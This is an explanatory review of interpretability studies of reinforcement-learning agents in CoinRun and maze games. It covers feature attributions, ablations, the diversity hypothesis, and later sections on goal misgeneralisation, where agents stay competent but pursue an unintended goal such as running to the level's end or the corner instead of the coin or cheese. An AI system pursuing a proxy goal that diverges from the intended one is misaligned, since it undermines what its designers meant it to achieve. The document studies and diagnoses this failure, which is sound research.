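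Even a feature that seems easy to interpret can respond to unrelated things in different parts of the frame, because every CoinRun frame has the same layout. To allow for this, Hilton and colleagues found, for each position, the frame where the feature activated most strongly. For the coin feature, the left half of the resulting picture was mostly blank because coins never appear to the left of the agent. But in the top left corner, the feature responded strongly to the horizontal speed square when it was white, which means that the agent was running right at full speed.

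So this feature responds to coins in one part of the image and to the speed indicator in another. This presumably causes the agent little trouble, because the fully connected layers have separate weights for each position and can treat a response in the corner differently from one near a wall on the right. But a person who has seen only the usual patches would call the feature a coin detector, and might attribute any effect of ablating it to coins when part of the effect came from losing the speed information.

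In a later comment on another group's CoinRun experiments, Hilton described a more general problem with dataset examples. The examples show only the most extreme cases, so a pattern that only slightly raises a feature's activation can appear in nearly all of them. Suppose a feature's activation is 1.0 for the end of a platform and 1.2 if there is also a buzzsaw beside it. Even if only one platform in twenty has a buzzsaw, all the top examples will show one, and a researcher would naturally label the feature "buzzsaw". Something like this seems to have happened with the feature labeled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". According to Hilton, every dataset example for it contains a buzzsaw, but in recordings of the agent's play the feature is often active on platforms without one.

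*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports a similar error with a language model. Single neurons and combinations of neurons appeared to encode one simple concept when they actually encoded something much more complicated. The paper attributes this partly to ordinary text datasets covering only a narrow part of the range of possible sentences, and CoinRun frames are an even narrower sample.

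Looking at weaker examples, as the second Salient ImageNet study did, would catch many of these errors. Hilton and colleagues had no similar check by independent workers, but their interface showed the attributions frame by frame over whole episodes. Anyone who watched long enough could see a feature respond to something its label doesn't mention.

### Attributions with the wrong sign

The value attributions mostly had the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies. They were also concentrated in very few places. In one frame, which the researchers say they cherry-picked, ten position-channel pairs accounted for over 80% of the total absolute attribution.

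In the same frame, however, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it. It is hard to see why part of a buzzsaw would raise the value estimate. Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that this happens because the network's inputs are correlated. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the same estimate as long as the coin and wall appear together, so training does not favor either one.

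In the second version, the wall has a negative attribution even though it is a sign that the agent has nearly succeeded. The attribution correctly describes the calculation, because this network subtracts 1% for a wall, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network treats walls as a danger. On a level with a coin but no wall, the first version would raise the estimate by 1% and the second by 3%.

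In unusual frames where the network produced extreme values, most features could have large positive and negative attributions at once, and much of the total attribution sometimes fell outside the named directions. Hilton and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but they mention one possible cause, which is that the factorisation gives every frame equal weight, so a few unusual frames hardly influence which directions it finds. This is awkward for anyone investigating an agent's mistakes, because they will be looking mostly at unusual frames.

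### A false coin and a false buzzsaw

To find mistakes, Hilton and colleagues searched for steps with an unusually high or low advantage, where an action turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted. In two of these steps, a feature responded to something that wasn't there.

In one case, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. According to the attributions, the rise came from the coin feature, which had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. For an agent that is certain to succeed, an estimate of 95% corresponds to a coin about 51 steps away and 98% to one about 20 steps away, so the shape raised the estimate as much as moving the coin about 31 steps closer would have.

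In the other error, the estimate instead fell from 94% to 85% for one step because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent itself, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the drop came from the feature's response to the agent.

Hilton and colleagues report that both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. The errors still show that a task-relevant feature can sometimes respond to scenery. The label "coin" describes what usually activates this feature, and the network has no separate check that a coin is present. Since the actor uses the same third layer, a false detection that lasted longer than one step might well have changed what the agent did.

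In one of the agent's real failures, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent has no memory, so it could not take the hidden buzzsaw into account. It drifted too far to the right, and when the buzzsaw reappeared, it was too late to avoid it. This is what one would expect if the agent relies on detecting buzzsaws in the current frame, though it is a single case that the researchers picked out.

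### Removing the buzzsaw and enemy features

The evidence so far linked the features to the value estimate. To test whether they affect the agent's actions, Hilton and colleagues removed two of them, the one for buzzsaws and the one for enemies moving left.

If v is the direction of the feature, the edit takes away the part of the activation that lies along it:

a′ = a − (a·v / v·v) v

For example, suppose there are two channels, the direction v is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 1). The activation's strength along v is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6v leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along v. Hilton and colleagues built this subtraction into the next layer's weights, so it applied at every position in every frame. Because the directions were close to single channels, the edit is roughly the same as disconnecting one channel from the layers above.

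Each edited agent then played 10,000 levels. The researchers also ran the original agent on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws, to see how it performs with no visual information about them. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, broken down by what killed it.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
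| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent died from buzzsaws about 34 times as often, while its deaths from enemies hardly changed. Without the enemy feature, its deaths from left-moving enemies rose about 29-fold, and its deaths from buzzsaws stayed the same.

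This is good evidence that the policy uses both features, and uses them for roughly what their labels describe. Removing part of a network can make an agent worse because the remaining layers receive activations unlike any in training. If that had been the main cause, each edit should have increased deaths of every kind. The researchers had found the features by dividing up the value estimate, so it was not guaranteed that the policy would use them too. Because the edited agents played whole levels, the figures also include the later consequences of each changed action, which a test on stored frames would miss.

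Hilton and colleagues say the edits had no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but when they removed the feature for left-moving enemies, deaths from right-moving ones rose from 12 levels to 97, far too many to be chance. They point out that enemies can turn round, so the agent may be colliding with an enemy that was moving left a moment earlier. That may well be right, but the figures alone can't rule out that the feature also helps with right-moving enemies. The other causes of death that an edit didn't target account for only five to 37 levels each, so a moderate side effect could go unnoticed. The test also counts only failed levels, so it wouldn't show whether an edited agent had become slower or more hesitant.

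Removing the buzzsaw feature had about 39% of the effect of making buzzsaws invisible. Invisible buzzsaws raised the agent's failure rate from 0.37% to 32.20%, an increase of 31.83 percentage points, while removing the feature raised it to 12.76%, an increase of 12.39 points. Hilton and colleagues repeated the procedure to find and remove more of the agent's response to buzzsaws, but they couldn't get beyond about 50% without damaging its other abilities.

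They conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" direction may be one, although they don't report removing it. The removed feature could carry well over half of the information about buzzsaws and still account for only 39% of the deaths. An agent approaching a buzzsaw sees it in many frames in a row and may need to react to it in only a few of them, so a weak remaining signal could be enough to save it most of the time.

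The experiment also doesn't explain how the later layers turn a buzzsaw detection into a well-timed jump. Hilton and colleagues showed that the coin feature raises the value estimate, but they didn't remove the feature, so they didn't show that it guides the agent's actions. When another group moved the coin elsewhere in the level, this same agent mostly ran past it.

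## Background features in CoinRun agents trained on few levels

The agent with the coin and buzzsaw features trained on new levels throughout. Hilton and colleagues also trained other agents with the same network architecture on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, which repeated during training. All of these agents learned to finish their training levels, but in those trained on the smallest sets, the features that most affected the value estimate responded largely to scenery.

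### From 100 levels to 100,000

In the agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly from the start of a level to the end. Hilton and colleagues take this to mean that the agent had memorised how many steps were left. If the coin gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.999, an agent certain to reach a coin n steps away has a value of 0.999ⁿ. This value rises almost linearly, from 0.905 at 100 steps away to 0.951 at 50 steps and 1 at the coin. An agent can't know n on an unfamiliar level, because levels differ in length and the end is out of view for most of the way.

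The researchers then applied the same analysis and found that the features that produced the smooth rise responded to background objects that have no effect on play, as in the earlier invented example of the cloud.

To see how this changes with the number of levels, Hilton and colleagues trained two agents on each of seven sets of levels. They tested each agent on 10,000 levels drawn from its own set and 10,000 from the full range. Two of the researchers then rated the eight features the analysis found in each agent, without being told how many levels it had trained on. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the first agent, then the second.

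| Training levels | Success on unseen levels | Features interpretable, rater 1 | Features interpretable, rater 2 | Average of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8%, 64.1% | 52.5%, 15% | 8.75%, 3.75% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.0%, 67.6% | 22.5%, 13.75% | 8.75%, 6.25% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.9%, 73.5% | 11.25%, 15% | 10%, 21.25% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 89.9%, 90.4% | 45%, 23.75% | 26.25%, 45% | 35% |
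| 10,000 | 97.5%, 97.4% | 90%, 53.75% | 56.25%, 72.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.7%, 98.9% | 75%, 90% | 90%, 83.75% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3%, 99.4% | 91.25%, 96.25% | 70%, 77.5% | 84% |

Success rates on the training levels would not have revealed any of this. They were above 99.3% for all fourteen agents and highest for the two trained on 100 levels, at 99.96% and 99.97%.

Success on unseen levels and the feature ratings both rose with more training levels, but not always together. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success rose by about 11 points while the ratings did not improve. The agents trained on 3,000 levels finished 90% of unseen levels, but raters gave their features an average of only 35%. So an agent can finish most new levels even when people can make little sense of the features its value estimate depends on most.

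The ratings are too noisy to compare individual agents. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one rater gave 52.5% and the other 8.75%. At 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 levels, the raters disagreed about which of the two agents had the more interpretable features. The broad trend is more reliable, because the lowest rating for any agent trained on 10,000 levels or more (53.75%) is above the highest for any agent trained on fewer (52.5%).

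### The scoring rule

A feature scored well if it consistently focused on the same objects and if its value attributions made sense. Hilton and colleagues give the example that background objects should not be relevant to the value estimate.

The raters must have given partial credit or judged each feature several times, because a simple count of eight features would produce only multiples of 12.5%, and one of the reported figures is 3.75%.

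Hilton and colleagues call their rating process subjective and noisy, though they think this may be unavoidable. They also acknowledge that raters could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, since a smooth value curve suggests a small set of levels. Because rating was tedious, they stopped once they thought the trend was clear, which can make a trend look stronger than it is. They describe the results as "primarily illustrative".

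I think a bigger problem is the second condition itself.

Suppose a feature responds only to one particular cloud and, on the training levels, raises the value estimate by the right amount whenever that cloud appears. The feature is easy to describe, but it still scores lower under the rule because clouds have nothing to do with playing well. The score therefore combines whether people can describe a feature with whether the feature makes sense for the task.

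This rule may explain part of the trend. An agent with few training levels can predict value well from scenery, so more of its eight features will respond to scenery, and its score will fall even if all eight are easy to describe. Each published rating combines both conditions in one number, so nobody can tell how much of the trend comes from each. The rule may also explain some of the disagreement between raters. A rater who gave half the marks for consistency would give a clear cloud detector 50%, while one who insisted on sensible attributions would give it 0%.

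Hilton and colleagues say they needed many training levels to find any interpretable features, which suggests that the 100-level agent's features were hard to describe. But they also say these features focused on background objects, so someone must have recognised what at least some of them responded to. In the Salient ImageNet study, workers judged consistency separately and found most of the spurious features consistent. That study used a different kind of network, but it shows that features for surroundings can be nearly as consistent as features for objects.

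The choice of features also matters, because the eight features came from value attributions and so are the ones that most affect the value estimate. The 100-level agent might have a good buzzsaw detector that its policy uses, but the detector would be left out if scenery affected the value estimate much more. A fairer comparison would pick features without regard to the value function, show raters only image patches, and ask separately what each feature responds to and whether that matters in the game.

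### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues propose a general explanation, the diversity hypothesis, which holds that an agent usually develops features people can interpret if and only if its training data are diverse enough. The diversity has to be at the same level of abstraction as the features, so varied arrangements of objects should lead to interpretable features for objects. This fits the agent trained on endless new levels, whose interpretable features were mostly in the layer that located objects. Training on a fixed set of levels reduces the variety of arrangements, and the ratings fell, as the hypothesis predicts.

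The argument for "only if" is that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general. With few training levels, an agent can succeed using detectors that work only on those levels, so training does not favor more general ones.

Hilton and colleagues don't claim that diversity is always enough to produce a feature, because the feature must also be relevant to the task. If every level had differently shaped clouds, for example, an agent still wouldn't need a cloud detector. They expect diversity to be enough in most cases, because they think a lack of it is usually what stops an agent from generalising.

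Both arguments assume that general features and interpretable features are largely the same, but there may be exceptions. A detector for one cloud in one level is easy to describe but not general. The non-robust features of image classifiers predict the class of new photographs, but people can't see them.

It is also unclear what counts as "diverse enough". If an agent trained on varied data still had no interpretable features, a defender of the hypothesis could always say that the data needed to be more varied. In this experiment, the average rating passed 50% somewhere between 3,000 and 10,000 levels, but the hypothesis didn't predict where this would happen. Hilton and colleagues ask, as an open problem, whether one could predict how much diversity is needed.

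Some of their results fit the hypothesis poorly. More variety in small visual patterns should have made the optimised images readable, but retraining the agent with randomly generated pictures for the objects didn't help. They suggest that diversity may need to be judged relative to what the task requires, since an agent can ignore varied textures if a few pixels are enough to identify a buzzsaw. The lack of visual variety also seemed to spoil the optimised images for every layer after the first, including the one that locates objects, whereas the hypothesis treats each level of abstraction separately. This may only be a problem with the method, which works backwards through the early layers.

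Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven" and leave open whether hard-to-interpret features persist in agents trained on diverse data. Even with 100,000 levels, the raters withheld about 16% of the marks. More levels might replace memorised features with general ones, or they might add general features that push the memorised ones out of the top eight. In the second case, the memorised features could still affect the agent, but an analysis of the top eight would miss them. Hilton and colleagues also speculate that large enough networks might develop interpretable features without diverse data.

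No later study seems to have tested the hypothesis by varying the number of levels and rating the resulting features. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) varied the number of training levels from 1 to 10,000 in multi-agent games. Training on more levels raised scores on unseen levels and slightly lowered scores on training levels, much as in CoinRun, but these results concern performance, not features.

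Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, made saliency maps for five agents trained on just 10 CoinRun levels. One agent got extra reward for reaching situations it predicted badly, and its maps gradually concentrated on platform edges and collectible objects. This result doesn't clearly count against the hypothesis, even though ten levels are hardly diverse. An agent can use a platform edge as a landmark in a memorised level, just as it can use a cloud, and a saliency map doesn't show whether it does so. Pandev also had no agents trained on more levels for comparison.

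### What the value function gains from scenery

Suppose two training levels look the same at the start except for their backgrounds. The coin is 40 steps away in one and 400 steps away in the other, and in both the best action is to run right. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a coin worth 1, the true values are

0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96 and 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

A value function that ignores the background has to give both openings the same estimate. If the two levels are equally common, its best estimate is about 0.82, which is off by about 0.15 in each level, for an average squared error of 0.021. Using the background can reduce this error to zero. Training the value function reduces this kind of error, so it favours the background feature. The feature doesn't improve the policy in this frame, because running right is best in both levels.

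Raileanu and Fergus found the same near-linear rise in value on a level of the slightly different Procgen version of CoinRun as they did in Ninja. As in Ninja, the agent had trained on 200 levels, and an agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. They show only one CoinRun level, but single levels of Climber and Jumper gave similar curves.

They also looked at value estimates for the opening frames of 200 training levels in Ninja, Climber and Jumper. Since the end of a level isn't visible from the start, an agent that can't recognise levels should give every opening a similar value. The estimates became more alike as the number of training levels increased, which again suggests that agents trained on few levels recognise them individually.

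Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on six sets of between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that, in most games, agents with less accurate value functions did better on unseen levels. They take this as support for the view that accurate value estimates come from memorised details that harm the policy. But these agents also differed in how many levels they trained on. More levels are harder to memorise, which makes the value function less accurate, and they also give the policy more to learn from, so the correlation would appear even if the value function had no effect on the policy.

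### Whether the policy uses the scenery too

The agents trained on 100 CoinRun levels failed about 37% of unseen levels, so their policies had learned something that doesn't carry over to new levels. They may have used scenery to recall what to do, with rules such as "jump when this cloud appears". Or they may have responded to platforms and hazards but met too few arrangements to learn good timing. Hilton and colleagues don't report removing the background features from these agents, so there is no equivalent of the buzzsaw test to distinguish the two explanations.

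Raileanu and Fergus came close to a direct test. They took 1,000 frames from 20 training levels and made ten copies of each with different backgrounds. The right action is the same in every copy, so any change in the output is due to the background. They compared PPO agents with their own agents, whose policy network is separate from the value function and predicts advantages. With the same number of training levels, the PPO agents' internal activations changed more when the background changed.

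The comparison of the policies themselves was inconclusive. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to compare action probabilities before and after the change, and found no significant difference between the methods. They point out that this measure can mislead because several Procgen actions do the same thing. In Ninja, for instance, two actions move the agent right. If a new background changed their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, the divergence would be about 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the agent would move right every time. Adding the probabilities of equivalent actions would have solved this problem, as would letting the agents keep playing with the new backgrounds and counting the levels they finished.

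The rest of their evidence comes from changing how agents train. On CoinRun, where the maximum score is 10, the standard PPO agent scored 9.4 on its 200 training levels and 8.6 on unseen ones. An agent with a separate policy network that predicted advantages scored 9.8 and 9.2. A variant that predicted advantages but used a single network for the policy and the value function generalised less well across all the games, which suggests that training the policy's layers to predict value harms generalisation somewhat.

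Raileanu and Fergus then tried to remove the countdown from the policy network. They trained another small network to guess which of two frames from an episode came first, using the policy's features for each frame, and trained the policy network to keep those guesses no better than chance. This should help if it harms the policy to have features that reveal how far through a level the agent is. The CoinRun score on unseen levels rose from 9.2 to 9.4, but the average across all sixteen games rose only from 162.3 to 163.7, with a standard deviation of about 6, on the scale where the standard agent scores 100. The weakest of the six settings they tried worked best. So once the policy had its own network, any remaining countdown information seems to have done it little harm.

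Garcin and colleagues attribute the benefit to separating the networks, which improved scores on both training and unseen levels. Adding advantage prediction to a separate policy network made no noticeable difference. Raileanu and Fergus had cited earlier experiments in which agents with separate networks hardly learned unless the policy network was also trained to make another prediction. The training schedule may account for some of this disagreement. Garcin and colleagues trained the separate critic for nine passes over each batch of data and the actor for one, compared with three passes for the shared network, so separation wasn't the only difference in their comparison. Network size alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the separate networks did better than a shared one with four times as many parameters.

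They also measured what percentage of the information about the current level in the observations ended up in the actor's features. It was 65.2% when the actor shared its layers with the critic and 52.3% when it had its own. The separate critic captured 88.4%. So the value function seems responsible for some of the level-specific information in a shared network, but a policy with its own network still has plenty.

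Some of that information may be harmless. If one level has twice as many pits as another, a feature that only signals when to jump will be active more often there, so its activity will reveal something about the level. A policy can therefore contain information about the level without any background features. Garcin and colleagues prove that even an ideal policy may carry some information of this kind.

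They do give a mathematical reason to worry about large amounts of it:

(average value on training levels) − (average value on all levels) ≤ √(2D² · I / n)

Here n is the number of training levels, I is the information about the level in the actor's features, and D is twice the largest possible value. For CoinRun with 200 levels and a maximum value of 10, D is 20 and I is at most ln 200, or about 5.3. The gap between scores on training levels and new levels can then be at most 4.6 points. The standard agent's actual gap was 0.8, so the limit is very loose. Reducing the information by 20% would lower the limit only to 4.1. The formula shows that a policy with no information about the level can't do worse on new levels, but it doesn't show that a policy with a lot of information will do worse.

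The results for other algorithms are mixed. PPG, a relative of PPO, occasionally trains the policy's layers to predict value, using data from 32 rounds of play at once. When Garcin and colleagues separated PPG's networks, the actor's share of the level information rose from 70.0% to 75.5%, yet PPG does much better than PPO on unseen levels. In PPO, an extra training objective that made the actor separate situations by their value raised its share to 84.7% and generally lowered scores.

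Garcin and colleagues attribute PPG's success to the variety in its larger batches, which they think leads the policy's layers to learn cues to value that hold on every level. A visible coin is such a cue, unlike a cloud that appears in only one level. Their measure of "level-invariant" information doesn't fully separate the two, because it counts any information the features carry about value once the level is known. A detector for a cloud ten steps before the coin carries a lot of information about value within its own level, so the measure would count this memorised scenery as level-invariant too.

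A more recent experiment limits what the policy can use, rather than what it learns to predict. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) divided each Procgen observation into patches and trained the network to block most of the connections between them, aiming to keep only 5% of the paths from the input to the action. They point out that an ordinary mask over the pixels can fail on new levels because the network that computes it sees the whole image and can learn to rely on the background. In their design, each blocking decision in the first layer depends on only two patches.

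After training on 200 levels, these agents generalised significantly better to unseen levels than standard PPO agents and agents with pixel masks. The improvement was large in Dodgeball, where the best action usually depends on a small part of the image. This would be expected if ordinary policies use parts of the image they don't need. But the blocked parts could include distant platforms and enemies as well as scenery, and a restriction this severe might help just by making it harder to memorise anything.

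## What a coin or cheese feature says about an agent's goal

The CoinRun agent that Hilton and colleagues published has a coin feature, but it hasn't learned to go and get the coin, as another group found by moving the coin. The feature seems to indicate that goal because, unlike scenery, the coin is what the player is supposed to reach.

### The moved coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 levels of Procgen's CoinRun, where the coin is always at the far right of the level. They then tested it on new levels with the coin at a random reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The published agent did the same in this test.

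An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often, so collecting it in over half of levels doesn't show that an agent has partly learned the right goal. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The paper attributes the 3.63-point difference to the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept moving right.

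In the later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent in a new situation stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Simply falling into the lava would be a different kind of failure. In their sense, an agent has the goal of reaching the end of the level if describing it that way helps to predict what it does, whether or not anything in the network represents that goal. On the training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same actions, so watching the agent there could not distinguish the two goals.

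The later version also includes a way to separate a wrong goal from mere incompetence. It compares how probable a path is if the agent is heading for some square, p_agt, with how probable it is if the agent only follows a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it, p_dev. If both are equally likely beforehand, then

p(goal-directed | path) = p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev)

In a small grid, a path to the goal's former location scored 0.9999, the same as a path to the real goal. A path that imitated an agent lost in unfamiliar surroundings scored 0.07. The researchers generated these paths to check the formula, so none came from a trained network. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

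### How many moved coins are enough

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random place in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the training levels. The agent ran past the coin less often in the test as this percentage rose. One reader estimated from their graph that random coins in 2% of levels cut these failures to about a third of the original rate.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result, then trained an agent with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. That agent collected coins anywhere in a level, even where it had never seen one during training.

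Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few such levels may not be enough. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal can do badly there by the right one. Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing and scores run from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss satisfies

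average loss ≤ α · 1 + (1 − α) · 0 = α

With α at 2%, this policy comes within 0.02 of the best possible average. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and a run that stops within 0.02 of it may stop at this policy. We can't tell from this argument how often that will happen.

To find out, they built three kinds of maze, which their agents saw as simple 15-by-15 grids instead of camera-like images. In one, the cheese usually lay in a corner, and agents learned to go to the corner even when the cheese wasn't there, until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and moving it off the dish in about 1% of levels was enough to stop agents from going to an empty dish. The third, in which agents spend keys to open chests, also needed about 10%. They say 2% prevented the failure in CoinRun, which slightly overstates a cut to a third,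 and the figure doesn't carry over to other games.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on the levels that would correct it, so training shows it more of them. In the corner maze, every regret-based method they tried worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best method worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share they tested, down to 0.001%, but it relied on an algorithm that calculates the best possible score exactly. With an estimate based on the agent's past scores instead, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests.

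### Looking for the coin inside the network

To find out what had happened to the coin feature, Koch and colleagues also applied Hilton and colleagues' tools to the published agent while it played levels with a moved coin. The coin now generally got no positive value attribution, and the factorisation produced no single feature that stood out as the coin feature. Coins appeared among the examples for several features, sometimes with buzzsaws and sometimes with coloured ground. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive, because the network was evidently still sensitive to coins in some way that depended on the surroundings.

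In one episode, the agent's value estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall at the end of the level than when a coin was in view.

The later version of the paper tests this on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without. The average value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also made saliency maps from the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each pixel, and these highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The maps are weaker evidence because their signs were hard to interpret (buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value), so the researchers looked only at the size of the effects. They accept that the coin may still matter somewhat.

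Their last test used an end wall that the agent could walk through. The value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lies in training. If the agent had been seeking the situations that the critic rated highest, it should have stopped there or come back, but it walked on through the wall in all 114 cases. Koch and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, the actor had learned to move right, and neither had learned to value the coin. This difference between the actor and the critic is less surprising given that a training level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin, so the policy was never trained on what to do past the end.

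### Hilton's objections

In a comment on these results, Hilton said he had no doubt that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he raised several problems with the feature analysis.

The published agent had trained on the original CoinRun, but the levels with the moved coin came from the Procgen version, which lacks the two squares that show the agent's speed. The coin feature also responded to one of those squares, so its activation could change on Procgen levels even with the coin in its usual place. Hilton pointed out that he and his colleagues had published trained networks for both versions, which would let anyone repeat the analysis without this mismatch.

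He also objected that the group had used the new levels both to select the features and to measure their attributions. If the old coin direction still raised the value estimate, but by less than before, it could drop off the factorisation's short list of features and seem to have vanished. He suggested selecting the features on normal levels and measuring their attributions on the levels with the moved coin.

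Even a real fall in the coin's attribution would have two possible explanations, because an attribution is an activation times an average gradient. Suppose the attribution falls from 0.03 to 0.01. The activation may have dropped from 3 to 1 while the gradient stayed at 0.01, which would mean that the early layers detect coins less well in unfamiliar places. Or the activation may have stayed at 3 while the gradient dropped to about 0.003, which would mean that the early layers detect coins as well as before but the later layers respond to them less. Hilton expected a mixture of the two. Comparing the feature's activation on coins in familiar and unfamiliar places would show how much each contributes, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

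His warning about dataset examples applies here too, since a feature whose top examples all contain a coin and a buzzsaw may respond mostly to the buzzsaw and only slightly to the coin.

These objections don't undermine the main result. Koch and colleagues' own agent trained and played on the same version of the game, and two replications found the same behaviour. Neither the test on 950 images nor the test with the permeable wall depends on selecting features. But the analysis can't establish that the published agent's coin feature broke up or lost its influence when the coin moved, although it may have done.

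The original label can therefore be accurate. If a coin in view always means that the end is near, it makes sense for the coin to raise the value estimate, even if it has no effect on the policy.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

In a maze agent, by contrast, researchers showed that features for the goal object affect where the agent goes. The agent comes from the same group that ran the moved-coin experiment. That group had trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They later trained fifteen networks, placing the cheese in the top right square for the first, at random within the top right 2-by-2 block for the second, and so on.

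Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the network trained with a 5-by-5 block. They placed the cheese all over the maze and looked at 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was near the corner or the decision square, and a statistical model using three such distances predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time. They conclude that the agent has at least two goals, and that the maze's layout affects which one it pursues.

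They then looked at a layer with 128 channels, about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16-by-16 map of the maze, so the layer has 32,768 activations. By moving the cheese around and looking at the maps, they found eleven channels that were active wherever the cheese was.

To test this, they replaced the activations in the eleven channels with activations from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was somewhere else. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but they also carry some other information.

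A second comparison included eleven randomly chosen channels as a control. The table gives the average change in action probabilities across all open squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese channels, as expected. But about 70% of the effect of swapping these channels (0.88 out of 1.26) had nothing to do with moving the cheese. Mini and colleagues say the effect of position is weaker than they would expect if their description were entirely right. Averaging over all squares probably hides some of this effect, because in much of a maze the same step leads towards both the cheese and the corner.

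They also tried steering the agent. They set a single activation in one of the eleven channels, number 55, to a high value at the position of some target square. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though it wouldn't go just anywhere. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the agent was to walk straight to the target, averaged per step:

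P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the right action at each of the n steps. In 13-by-13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with smaller edits to all eleven channels. These figures describe single steps rather than how often the agent reaches the target. If every step of a ten-step path has a probability of 0.647, the agent walks the whole path without a detour only about 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6%, though it may still reach the target by a less direct route. The unedited agent scores well for squares near its usual route to the corner. The edits raised the score at every distance from that route, but distant targets remained harder to reach.

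Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of responding to cheese. Similarly, the CoinRun agent could still avoid many buzzsaws without its buzzsaw feature.

In another experiment, they recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from the layer's activations while the agent was moving. This made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. In several mazes, though not all, it acted just as if the cheese were absent. Adding the difference instead of subtracting it had no effect.

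Mini and colleagues reached their main conclusion without explaining the other 117 channels. They changed the eleven channels and the agent changed course, which is true whatever the rest of the network does. The other channels matter for questions the study leaves open, such as where the remaining response to cheese comes from and how the network steers the agent to the corner in one maze and to the cheese in another. For comparison, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* describes a policy with no unexplained parts.

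The policy in this 2026 work is a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that a person can read from top to bottom. It was trained in a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner. A reader could tell from the tree alone that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, and the agent did get stuck when the goal or the lava moved.

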